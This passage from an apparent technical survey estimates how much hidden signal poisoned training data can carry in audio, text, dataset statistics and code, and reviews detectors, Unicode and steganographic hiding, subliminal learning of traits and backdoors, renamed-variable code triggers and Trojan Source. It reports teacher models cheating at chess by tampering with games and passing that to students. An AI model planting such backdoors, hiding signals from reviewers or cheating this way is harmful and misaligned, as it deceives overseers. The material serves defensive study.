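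If a codec produces 8,000 bits for one second of sound, at most 8,000 of the 86,000 hidden bits can survive, and the tokens also have to describe the speech. But a trigger needs only 20 bits. Acoustic tokens, the kind codecs produce, retain pitch, pronunciation and rhythm, according to *Bridging the Gap between Continuous and Informative Discrete Representations* (2025), so triggers based on those properties could survive. Tokens designed mainly to capture the meaning of speech should remove more of these triggers.

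Some models use continuous measurements of the sound instead of tokens. According to Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous measurements preserve more of the speaker's expression but also give attackers more to exploit.

### Detecting triggers in use

STEP, Wang and colleagues' detector, looks for triggers in recordings given to a trained model. It changes each recording in two ways and checks whether the model's output changes.

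First, the detector mixes the recording with other speech. This usually changes the model's answer for an ordinary recording, but a strong trigger can keep the answer the same. Second, the detector makes changes that leave the words intact, such as adding noise or echo, filtering the sound or altering its speed. An ordinary recording should usually get the same answer, while a fragile trigger may stop working. The detector learns what is normal from clean recordings alone and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

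Wang and colleagues tested STEP on a model that identifies speakers, using seven kinds of trigger. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the setting where the share of triggered recordings the detector misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags. STRIP is an older detector that relies only on mixing recordings.

| Trigger | STEP: equal error rate | STRIP: equal error rate |
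|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.06% | 0.52% |
| Environmental sound | 0.31% | 0.12% |
| Audible tone | 0.51% | 0.77% |
| Emotional tone | 6.78% | 29.67% |
| Echo of a room | 7.53% | 30.19% |
| Musical style effect | 8.13% | 18.97% |
| Raised pitch with masked sound | 8.47% | 14.51% |
| Average | 4.54% | 13.54% |

Both detectors find added sounds more easily than changes to the whole recording. STEP's error rate also rose to about 11% when Wang and colleagues switched to simpler models that recognise spoken commands. They poisoned 20% of the training data, much more than the ultrasonic and pitch attacks did. They did not test triggers designed to evade the detector.

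Even a 4.54% error rate causes many false alarms when triggers are rare. If 100 of a million recordings contain a trigger, STEP would catch about 95 of them at this setting but also flag about 45,000 clean recordings. STEP also needs a trained model to query, so it cannot screen recordings before the first round of training.

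## Text: almost no invisible changes, but many ways to say the same thing

A pixel can go from brightness level 100 to 101 and look the same, but no change to a word is that small. Language models read text as tokens from a fixed list, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each token has a number, but adding 1 to that number usually gives an unrelated token. Changing one letter of "cat" gives another word, such as "cut", or a spelling mistake. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) consider hidden backdoors fundamentally harder to build in text than in images for this reason.

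Text can still carry hidden signal in three layers. The encoding layer is how a computer stores the characters. The wording layer is the choice of words, word order and style, and the content layer is what the text claims.

### Characters that readers can't see

Computers store each character as a number defined by the Unicode standard. Some characters have different numbers but look the same on screen, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Others, called zero-width characters, take up no space. Readers see nothing unusual, but a language model may receive different tokens.

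This layer can hide a lot of data from a human reader. An English text of 500 tokens has about 2,000 characters, and an attacker can encode one bit after each by either inserting a zero-width character or not, which gives 2,000 bits. Cyrillic has look-alikes for a, c, e, o, p, x and y, which make up about a third of the letters in English text, so choosing whether to swap each one adds roughly 500 bits.

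A simple program can remove nearly all of this. Zero-width characters and words that mix two alphabets are rare in ordinary English, so a filter can search for them directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as fragile, because text normalisation, document conversion or copying and pasting can destroy the hidden data.

Unicode normalisation, which rewrites equivalent characters in one standard form, removes only some hidden signals. Even its broadest forms, which replace full-width letters and joined letters such as "ﬁ" with ordinary ones, keep the zero-width space and don't merge Cyrillic letters with their Latin look-alikes. Model builders need extra rules for those, and the rules must suit the language, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside words and replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would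 ruin Russian text. Invisible and look-alike characters can also hide signals in source code.

### Wording and content

"The company started selling the drug in May" and "In May, the firm put the drug on sale" are visibly different, but the change fits the semantic budget, and a reader who has only one version has no reason to suspect a change. Such changes also tend to survive when text is added to a training set. Yan and colleagues note that compression often degrades text less than it degrades images, audio or video.

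In the content layer, the attacker instead changes the meaning of the text. "The drug lowers blood pressure" reads equally well whether it is true or false. Like the customer's altered age, a false statement falls outside the semantic budget, but a reader can still miss it. A perplexity filter is also unlikely to reject it if the sentence is fluent.

Hu and colleagues used this layer in their fake changelogs and forum answers, and Graf and colleagues used it in texts that favoured one company over its rival. An attacker can create such a slant using only true statements, by leaving out the unfavourable ones. A reader who fact-checked each sentence would then find nothing wrong, and the slant might be visible only across many texts.

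### About 1,500 bits in 500 tokens

Entropy per token, the average number of bits needed to specify the next token, measures how much free choice a writer has:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probabilities in language models are often this lopsided.

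Bai and colleagues used Llama 2 to estimate the entropy of human tweets at 2.95 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token text has room for about 1,500 bits. The 256-by-256-pixel photograph had room for roughly 500,000 bits at 45 dB, more than 300 times as many. To match it, an attacker would have to write about 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

The 1,500 bits cover choices about both what to say and how to say it. Writing "Paris" instead of "Rome", for example, uses some of those bits but changes the meaning. If the meaning has to stay the same, the wording can carry fewer bits. The estimate also depends on the kind of text and on the model that supplies the probabilities.

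The next table compares the tweets with text that language models wrote at their standard settings. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, where the model continued passages of web text. The other models wrote tweet-like comments for Bai and colleagues.

| Text | Entropy per token | Total for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.9 bits | 2,950 bits |
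| Human tweets, estimated with Llama 2 | 2.95 bits | 1,475 bits |
| Qwen2 | 2.08 bits | 1,040 bits |
| Mistral | 0.94 bits | 470 bits |
| Llama 2 | 0.60 bits | 300 bits |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and predicts text less accurately than the others, so it spreads its probability over more tokens. The newer models write more predictably than people do. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) gives a similar range for Mistral, 0.91 to 1.05 bits.

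An attacker who uses a language model can increase the entropy by raising the temperature setting, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. This soon lowers the quality of the text. When Bai and colleagues raised Mistral's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, its entropy rose to 4.3 bits per token, but perplexity rose from 2.1 to 22.5.

Even the most predictable text in the table can hold a trigger. Twenty bits fit in about seven tokens of human tweets or 33 tokens of Llama 2's output.

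### Editing someone else's text

These figures apply to attackers who write the whole text. Attackers who edit an existing text have much less freedom, because they can replace only words that have a suitable synonym in context, and most sentences allow only a few natural word orders. Yan and colleagues therefore rate the capacity of both synonym replacement and word reordering as low.

If 40 words in a 500-token article each have one good synonym, and ten sentences work equally well in a second word order, an editor can hide 50 bits in the article. That is about 3% of what its author could have hidden while writing it.

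Inserting extra words doesn't add much capacity. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) describes a method that assigns a common word to each of the ten digits and adds these words to existing tweets. One example hides the number 21 in an 11-word tweet. Two digits carry 6.6 bits, whereas someone writing a tweet of that length from scratch could hide about 40. The added words may also read oddly, and anyone with the original can see them, as on Wikipedia, where the page history shows every edit.

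This limit gives training data only partial protection, because it applies only to attackers who have to work within other people's sentences. Someone who posts a comment or publishes a web page writes every word of it, and so can use the text's full capacity for hidden signal.

### How much of the budget hidden messages can use

Text steganography has also moved from editing existing text to generating new text. *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (2017), an early neural method, divided the vocabulary into two, four or eight groups, and the hidden message determined which group the next word had to come from. With eight groups, each word could carry three bits. But the best word was often in the wrong group, so storing more bits made the text worse. Allowing a few very common words in every group improved the text but reduced the capacity.

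Newer methods use the message in place of the random numbers that a language model uses to pick its tokens. The range-coding method treats a 16-bit message as a number between 0 and 65,535. At each step, it divides the remaining range among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities and writes the token whose share contains that number. A token with a probability of 65% leaves 65% of the range and so conveys 0.6 bits, while a token with a probability of 1% conveys 6.6 bits. A secret random shift at each step makes the choices follow the model's probabilities.

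On GPT-2, the method stored 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the available entropy. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) reached 98% to 99% on three newer models. Earlier methods with similar security guarantees used between 40% and 93% in the same tests. But the newer models write so predictably that even Pang and Bai's method stored only 0.67 bits per token on Llama 3 and 1.60 on Qwen2, or about 340 and 800 bits in 500 tokens.

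Readers could not detect the range-coded messages. For each of three models, three people judged 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without, and were right between 47% and 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Trained classifiers did no better. However, the texts without messages came from the same models, not from people, and none of the texts contained poison.

Text can carry much less hidden data if the message has to survive editing, as is also true of images. Bai and colleagues designed a method that still works if someone randomly alters about 7% of the bits that represent the text. At the standard temperature, it stored only 1.7 bits per 1,000 tokens with Llama 2 and 44 with Qwen2. An older method stored about 1,750 bits per 1,000 tokens with Qwen2, but the receiver could no longer read the message after errors in just 1% of the bits. Bai and colleagues' method stores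 less partly because its receiver doesn't need access to the language model.

A poisoner is also limited because a model in training can learn only from patterns that recur. In *SIMPLEMARK*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study watermarks that store a message in text by making certain tokens more likely. They prove that a watermark can't carry even one bit if it leaves every token's probability unchanged for a given secret key. Storing more bits generally requires changing the probabilities more.

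The range-coding method is consistent with this result. Its choices match the model's probabilities when averaged over the random shifts, but anyone who knows the key and the message can predict each token. A poisoner who repeats a wording pattern so that a model can learn it is in effect using the same key every time. The pattern makes some words or structures more common than in clean text, which a statistical test could in principle detect.

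### Triggers from rare words to writing styles

Many early text backdoors used a rare word or a meaningless string of letters as the trigger. A rare trigger is easier for the model to learn, but it is also easier for readers to notice and for perplexity filters to catch, since these filters reject text to which a language model assigns low probability.

Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise per token, where a token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. Suppose ordinary tokens average 3 bits of surprise and the trigger is a single token with 17 bits, a probability of about 1 in 130,000.

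| Text | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, without trigger | 3.00 bits | 8.0 |
| 20 tokens plus trigger | 3.67 bits | 12.7 |
| 500 tokens plus trigger | 3.03 bits | 8.2 |

The trigger raises the perplexity of a short sentence by more than half but hardly changes that of a long document, so a filter that scores whole documents would miss it. A more thorough filter deletes each word in turn and checks how far perplexity falls, which exposes a rare word in a document of any length. Long runs of random tokens, like those in the 250 gibberish documents, are easy to find without this step.

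Researchers then tried complete sentences as triggers. If each token has an ordinary 3 bits of surprise, a ten-token sentence has 30 bits, so it would appear by chance only about once in a billion tries, even though no single word stands out. But the same sentence appears in every poisoned text, often where it doesn't fit, so a search for duplicates can find it, and so can a reader who sees several of the texts.

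A syntactic trigger avoids this repetition by using a sentence structure, such as an opening clause that begins with "when". The words differ each time, so there is no phrase to search for. But ordinary writers use the same structure. If one clean sentence in a hundred has it, the trigger carries only 6.6 bits, and the training data contains many clean examples that contradict the planted rule. The attacker can choose a rarer structure, but the sentences may then sound stilted.

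Style triggers, such as old-fashioned or poetic language, combine many small choices of vocabulary and grammar, which together can make a style rare even if no single word is odd. Readers will notice the style but may assume it is the author's own, especially in a collection of web pages by many different people. It would be much more noticeable in a set of product manuals.

A wrong label can also reveal an attack. To test a backdoor in a sentiment classifier, researchers often take a plainly negative review that contains the trigger and label it "positive". A person who reads both the review and the label will notice the contradiction, however well the trigger is hidden. Text for pretraining a language model usually has no labels to check.

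In 2021, Wallace and colleagues poisoned training text without including the trigger, which was an ordinary phrase, such as a name, that users might type. They replaced words in the poisoned examples until the phrase was gone but training on the examples still taught the model to react to it. Searching the training set for the phrase would therefore find nothing suspicious.

According to Xue and colleagues, the replacements that hid the phrase could make the text less fluent, so perplexity filters could still catch it. Each example also had only a weak effect, and the attack performed poorly at low poison rates. Xue and colleagues compared it with an attack that left the phrase visible, using sentences from film reviews and ten models. The table gives the average success rates, with and without a set of existing filters that screened the training data.

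| Trigger phrase in the poisoned text | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 98% | 16% |
| Removed by Wallace and colleagues' method | 68% | 27% |

Removing the phrase thus weakened the attack overall but made it somewhat better at getting past filters. Xue and colleagues' own concealed triggers, which keep the text more fluent, got past the same filters considerably more often.

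Model builders could have another language model paraphrase every text before training, instead of looking for triggers. This should destroy most fixed sentences and unusual structures and much of the style, but it would also make the clean data more uniform and introduce some errors. It would do little against an attack in the content layer, because a good paraphrase of a false claim is still false.

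## Signals spread across a whole dataset

The capacities given for photographs, recordings and texts are how much a single item can hide. They can be misleading for a whole training set, because a change too slight to find in one item may be obvious in the average of thousands. A model trained on those thousands can also learn a pattern that isn't apparent in any single item.

### A word that shifts from 50% to 52%

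Suppose each review in a collection of 10,000 uses either "big" or "large" once, and the two words are equally common. An attacker can raise the share of "large" to 52% by replacing "big" in about 200 reviews. Each replacement fits the semantic budget, and an honest writer might have chosen the same word, so someone who reads the reviews one by one has no reason to reject any of them.

The share of "large" in a clean sample also varies by chance, typically by 50/√n percentage points for n reviews (the standard error). The table compares this error with the two-point shift. The last column shows how often a test is right if half of all samples are tampered with and the test flags any sample in which the share exceeds 51%.

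| Reviews | Standard error | Shift in standard errors | Test is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.04 | 51% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.4 | 58% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 2 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4 | 98% |

The third column is the s√m from the calculation for poisoned images, with a strength s of only 0.04 per item.

The budget in bits hardly reflects this difference. An inspector who judges each review alone leaves one bit per review, or 10,000 bits for the set. A second inspector counts how often the word appears and rejects any set where its share is more than three standard errors from 50%. This rule excludes only about 0.3% of all combinations, so it lowers the budget by less than a hundredth of a bit, but it catches the attacker's set about 84% of the time. A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can get the shift they need past inspection.

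The second inspector has to know which word to count and what its normal share is. Checking 20,000 words for shifts of four standard errors should produce about one false alarm in clean data. And if the normal share ranges from 48% to 52% between ordinary collections, a two-point shift could be ordinary variation. Training a model requires neither piece of information, because it adjusts the model to whatever regularities the data contain.

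A slight preference for the word "large" is harmless in itself, but it would matter for security if a preference like this in training data could teach a model something unrelated to it.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that does not visibly express the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love an animal, such as the cat. They give it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the sequence. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats,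 but when asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

If the filter accepts any list of ten three-digit numbers, the teacher has 1,000 options for each number, so each list can carry about 100 bits. That is far more than the fewer than six bits needed to pick one animal out of 50.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) later measured the size of the effect in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* by asking models which animal they love. The original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%. Students of a teacher that hated cats also named a cat in 39% of answers, so an attacker who wanted to turn a model against something might end up promoting it. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and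 3% of the time if their teacher hated it.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) summarises tests in which Cloud and colleagues looked for the signal in the numbers and could not find it. Other language models that judged the data did not identify the animal. Neither did a model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt, although training on such examples changes its preferences. Shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect, even though it doesn't change how often each number occurs. An inspector who only counted numbers, like the one who counted "large", would therefore miss what the student learns from.

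The transfer also mostly failed between different base models. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not pick up the teacher's preference for owls.

Two later results make the effect more relevant to poisoning. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, a team that includes three of the original researchers, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. This backdoor transferred to students trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to do the same in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

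The trait can also appear in another modality. Amjith and colleagues used their students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Preferences for colours and art styles hardly appeared in the images. The students had trained only on numbers, so inspecting pictures would not have revealed the source of the extra cats.

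### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the size of the add-on affects transfer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best with a small add-on, and a preference for eagles with one eight times as large. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

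The wording around the test question also affects how strongly a trait appears. A student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"). Without that instruction, it was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

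This conclusion may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains those models. In a 2026 post, Lawrence Feng also reports the effect with add-ons of every size, given enough data and a suitable learning rate.

### Four explanations

How can numbers carry a love of owls? Researchers had proposed four main explanations by 2026, and each leads to a different prediction.

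| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared initial weights | A student that starts from other weights does not acquire the trait |
| Entangled tokens | Removing the numbers linked to the animal stops the transfer |
| A steering vector | Removing one direction from the teacher's activations stops the transfer |
| No semantic content | Adding random noise to the models' weights strengthens the transfer |

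The first explanation comes from a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. Let Δ be a small change in weights that turns the base model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the base model and tries to reduce the squared difference first moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

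Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student is therefore guaranteed to move towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the input is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added extra outputs with no meaning to the network and trained a teacher on only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised digits well above chance, even though its training data contained none. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment and found that the angle between the student's first weight update and the teacher's weight change predicted very accurately how much would transfer.

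The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't specify how far the student moves. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in most of the number experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the base model and differs only in its instruction.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) use the theorem for detection in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They fine-tune a model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the change common to all the fine-tuning runs. With this method, they recovered animal preferences without knowing which animal to look for.

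In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that unrelated tokens can be entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises that of another. A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens using a much smaller set of internal numbers, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, so it can't adjust every token's score independently. Raising the probability of "owl" can therefore also raise that of "087". Conversely, putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls.

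Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training students only on numbers without such links, and the preference still transferred. They traced most of the effect to a few positions in the sequences where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different numbers. When they excluded those positions from training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

Entanglement explains some cases. Madl had student models copy a teacher that favoured a particular company or other named entity, and left its name out of what they copied. The students' probability of naming it still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times the original figure. Cutting the links between that name and its neighbours in the vocabulary almost eliminated the effect, while cutting random links did not. The effect did not require the students to start from the teacher's weights.

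### A steering vector or accidental traces

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector. This is a direction in the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. Adding the vector to the activations shifts the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. By their account, instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, which also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student can reproduce those changes most easily by learning a similar vector, which makes it love cats too.

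When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers transferred almost none of the preference. Numbers generated with the vector but without the instruction did transfer it. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

The explanation also accounts for why some traits do not transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference.

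Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the trait spreads through the meaning of the numbers. A cat-loving model might, for example, write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Random noise in the model's weights should drown out such associations and weaken the transfer. If the trait instead spreads through accidental connections in the weights, more noise should create more of them and strengthen the transfer. When the researchers added the same noise to the teacher and the student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong on a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong on a Llama model. They ran only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove noise is the cause in ordinary models.

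Blank and colleagues agree with Hadley and Gultepe that the traces in the numbers have no meaning of their own and depend on the particular model, but the two teams disagree about what the student learns from them. Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in students only when they had used one to create the teacher. When they instead instructed the teacher to have the preference, its students' behaviour changed just as much, but they found no such vector in the students. Training a single vector directly on that teacher's numbers also failed to transfer the preference.

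Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction to love an animal changed the model's activations, while Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a vector derived from requests to describe the animal. The two studies also used mostly different models. But the failure to train a vector directly is harder to reconcile with the idea that one vector is enough.

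Dubiński and colleagues found a similar limit with skills. Training a student on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single steering vector they could find reached 48.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training examples, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student.

Madl argues that these explanations are compatible, because different traits and training methods use different routes. This fits the results better than any single explanation. It also means a check designed for one route can give false reassurance about another. For example, Madl found that a tendency to agree with users' false statements passed through the body of the network, and four checks failed to detect it.

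### Why it takes so much data

Passing on a trait through number sequences takes far more examples than planting a visible backdoor. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass 16 animal preferences to student models. Preference for the intended animal rose more than preference for any other in two of the 16 cases with 1,000 sequences per animal, and in 14 with 40,000.

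Small datasets often produced a related preference, such as lions instead of tigers or whales instead of dolphins. Someone who tests a small sample of a dataset before using all of it may therefore see only a harmless oddity, or nothing. The same team also instructed a teacher to be evil. Automated judges considered 10.7% of its students' answers unsafe with 10,000 sequences and 33.7% with 40,000. The share was 2.0% for students of an ordinary teacher.

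*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) tested two possible reasons: a small dataset contains too little information about the trait, or it contains enough but random variation obscures it. Some students received the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, and others received only the tokens it had written. A few hundred sequences with full probabilities were enough to recover the teacher's steering vector almost exactly, while even tens of thousands with only the written tokens left students well short of it. The obstacle was therefore random variation rather than a lack of information.

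If a teacher gives one of two words a probability of 52% and the base model gives it 50%, the full probabilities show the shift immediately. A written answer shows only which word the teacher produced, so it takes about 10,000 answers for the shift to reach four standard errors.

Ordinary averaging does not explain everything, though. Chen and colleagues found that with enough data, both kinds of student started training in nearly the same direction, but ended up in different places. They explain this by splitting the steering vector into components. Some affect the numbers strongly and a student learns them quickly. Others barely affect the numbers, so recovering them means magnifying a faint effect, which also magnifies the noise. By the end of training, the noise in a component has a variance of about

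1 / (Nλ)

where N is the number of tokens the student trains on and λ is the Fisher information, or how strongly that component affects the teacher's choices. A component with a hundredth of the influence needs 100 times as much data for the same precision.

After a certain point, therefore, training for longer on the same data moves the student away from the teacher's vector. With 500 sequences, the student came closest after 100 updates. Each doubling of the data delayed this point, first to 190 updates and then to 330, 560 and 880.

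Repeating the same examples doesn't help much either, because every copy contains the same random choices. Dong and colleagues kept the total number of training examples at 60,000 and found that transfer was stronger when more of them were distinct. Chen and colleagues found that new answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as answers to new prompts.

Their analysis covers only teachers created with a known steering vector and students that learn a single vector. They have not tested whether it also holds for instructed teachers and ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues are consistent with the analysis. Their French backdoor used 90,000 sequences when students saw the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, and 4.5 million when students saw only the written numbers. The two versions also used different teachers, so noise may not explain the whole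 gap.

An attacker who posts text on the web supplies only written tokens and would have to place tens of thousands of items, whereas 250 documents were enough for visible gibberish. A company that fine-tunes its model on 100,000 answers from another model is more exposed, because all of those answers may carry the same trait.

### Transfer between model families

Later results show that subliminal learning is not always limited to copies of the same model, so builders cannot reliably avoid it by training on a different model's output.

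Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher it was a particular model, such as GPT or Claude, and trained a Gemma student on its output after excluding all the names. They tried five identities, including Qwen's own. With enough data, each became the student's most likely answer when asked which model it was, although GPT and Claude required 100,000 examples. Animal and plant preferences also transferred between model families, but more weakly and less consistently than between copies of one model. Ordinary Qwen output also changed the Gemma student somewhat, so the researchers measured each effect against a student trained on that output.

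Draganov and colleagues found that a related signal transferred between model families and that filtering the data removed little of it. In most of their tests, they poisoned every example in the fine-tuning set, which an outsider could rarely do. The target was usually an opinion about a person, country or religion, so the results may not apply to more complex behaviour. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

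## Code: strict syntax, free choice of names, comments and methods

In the number experiments, a filter that checked only the format of each answer left about 100 bits of free choice. Programming languages are strict about format too, since a missing bracket can stop a program from running. But they place few limits on how programmers name things, what they write in comments or which method they use.

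### 118 bits in 20 lines

Two programs can do the same thing and still differ in many ways. Programmers choose names for variables, which hold the program's values, and write comments, which explain the code to people and have no effect when it runs. They also choose the layout and the order of statements that don't depend on each other. Many tasks can be done with several different methods or libraries (collections of ready-made code), and a program may contain code that never affects the result. All of these choices fit the semantic budget because they don't change what the program does.

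The table shows an estimate of how much hidden signal a 20-line function can carry, based on assumed numbers of options for each choice.

| Free choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Names of six variables | 16 suitable names for each | 24 |
| Comments with 20 tokens in total | 3 bits per token, as in tweets | 60 |
| Layout | Two common styles in each of 10 places | 10 |
| Order of four independent statements | 24 possible orders | 4.6 |
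| Methods and library | Two methods for each of three steps, and four libraries | 5 |
| Unused code | None, or one of 1,000 statements in one of 20 places | 14.3 |
| Total | | 118 |

This is about six times what a trigger needs. It is also more than twice the 50 bits an editor could hide in a 500-token article, although the function is shorter. A programmer can freely rename a variable or rewrite a comment.

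Normalisation can remove much of this budget. A formatter, a tool that rewrites code in one standard layout, removes 10 bits. Renaming all the variables in order of appearance removes another 24, leaving 84. Deleting comments and unused code would leave fewer than 10 bits, too few for a 20-bit trigger, but a file with ten such functions could still hold 96 bits. These changes would probably also make the model worse, because names and comments help it connect a request in plain English with the right code.

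Formatting also helps human reviewers. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) recommends it as a defense against misleading layout, such as text that only looks like a comment, or code indented so far that some editors don't show it.

### Triggers in names and unused code

Unused code can serve as a trigger. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) gives the example of a bug-detection model that reports any program as safe if it contains a particular unused statement.

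Renamed variables are much harder to spot. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared three triggers on models that summarise functions or suggest names for them. The first was the same piece of unused code in every poisoned function, and the second was unused code that varied. The third was a set of new variable names, different for each function and chosen to push a simple model towards the attacker's answer.

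They then asked three people to find the poisoned functions in a sample. The inspectors found 4.45% of those with renamed variables, compared with 100% and 88.89% of those with the two kinds of unused code. They spent 126 minutes searching for the renamed variables, and 44 and 67 minutes for the others. With only three inspectors, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

Automated detectors showed a similar gap. The spectral signature method looks for training examples that stand out in a trained model's internal representations. ONION is a perplexity filter that deletes one word at a time. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each detector found.

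| Detector and task | Same unused code | Varied unused code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature, summaries | 94.7% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| Spectral signature, function names | 89.5% | 74.5% | 29.8% |
| ONION, summaries | 91.3% | 89.0% | 2.6% |

Without a detector, all three triggers worked almost every time. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also reports 100% success for all three kinds at a poison rate of 1%. When Yang and colleagues filtered the training data first, the unused-code triggers worked much less often, but the renamed variables still had a high success rate. A tool that renames every variable should remove this last trigger, since it consists only of variable names.

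### Trojan Source

These changes don't affect what a program does. An attacker can also change what the program does and hide the change from anyone reading the code on a screen. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that the code people see can differ from the code a compiler translates into instructions for a computer, even when both come from the same file. Unicode has invisible control characters that switch the direction of text, for documents that mix English with Hebrew or Arabic. These control characters can rearrange code on screen, but the compiler processes the code in the order in which the file stores it.

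In one example, a Python function should take 50 from a bank account holding 100. On screen, the word "return" appears to be part of a comment, but Python treats it as an instruction and ends the function before the subtraction, so the account still holds 100. Boucher and Anderson made such attacks work in 12 programming languages.

They also wrote pairs of functions whose names both looked like "sayHello", but one name in each pair used the Cyrillic letter that looks like an H. This worked in ten of the languages, though the Rust compiler already warned about the mixed alphabets.

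GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for the control characters and found 7,444 matches. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of them to be false alarms, such as badly formed text in right-to-left languages. The rest included a test case for a security tool and JavaScript deliberately made hard to read.

Before publishing, the researchers warned 19 companies and organisations, and nine committed to a fix. GitHub now displays a warning, and the code editor Visual Studio Code makes the characters visible by default. The Rust compiler reports an error, and GCC, a common compiler for C, gives a warning. The developers of LLVM, another compiler project, put the check in a separate tool to avoid slowing compilation. The Java team decided that code editors should handle the problem.

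In training data, this trick can deceive a person who inspects the code, but it can't deceive the model, which receives the characters in their stored order. It can also deceive people who supervise coding agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still lists Trojan Source as a risk for these agents, because someone asked to approve a command with administrator rights may see a different command from the one that will run.

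### Flaws that look like ordinary mistakes

An attacker can also write a flaw into the visible code. Such a flaw falls outside the semantic budget because the program no longer does what it should. It goes unnoticed only if reviewers don't read that line carefully enough.

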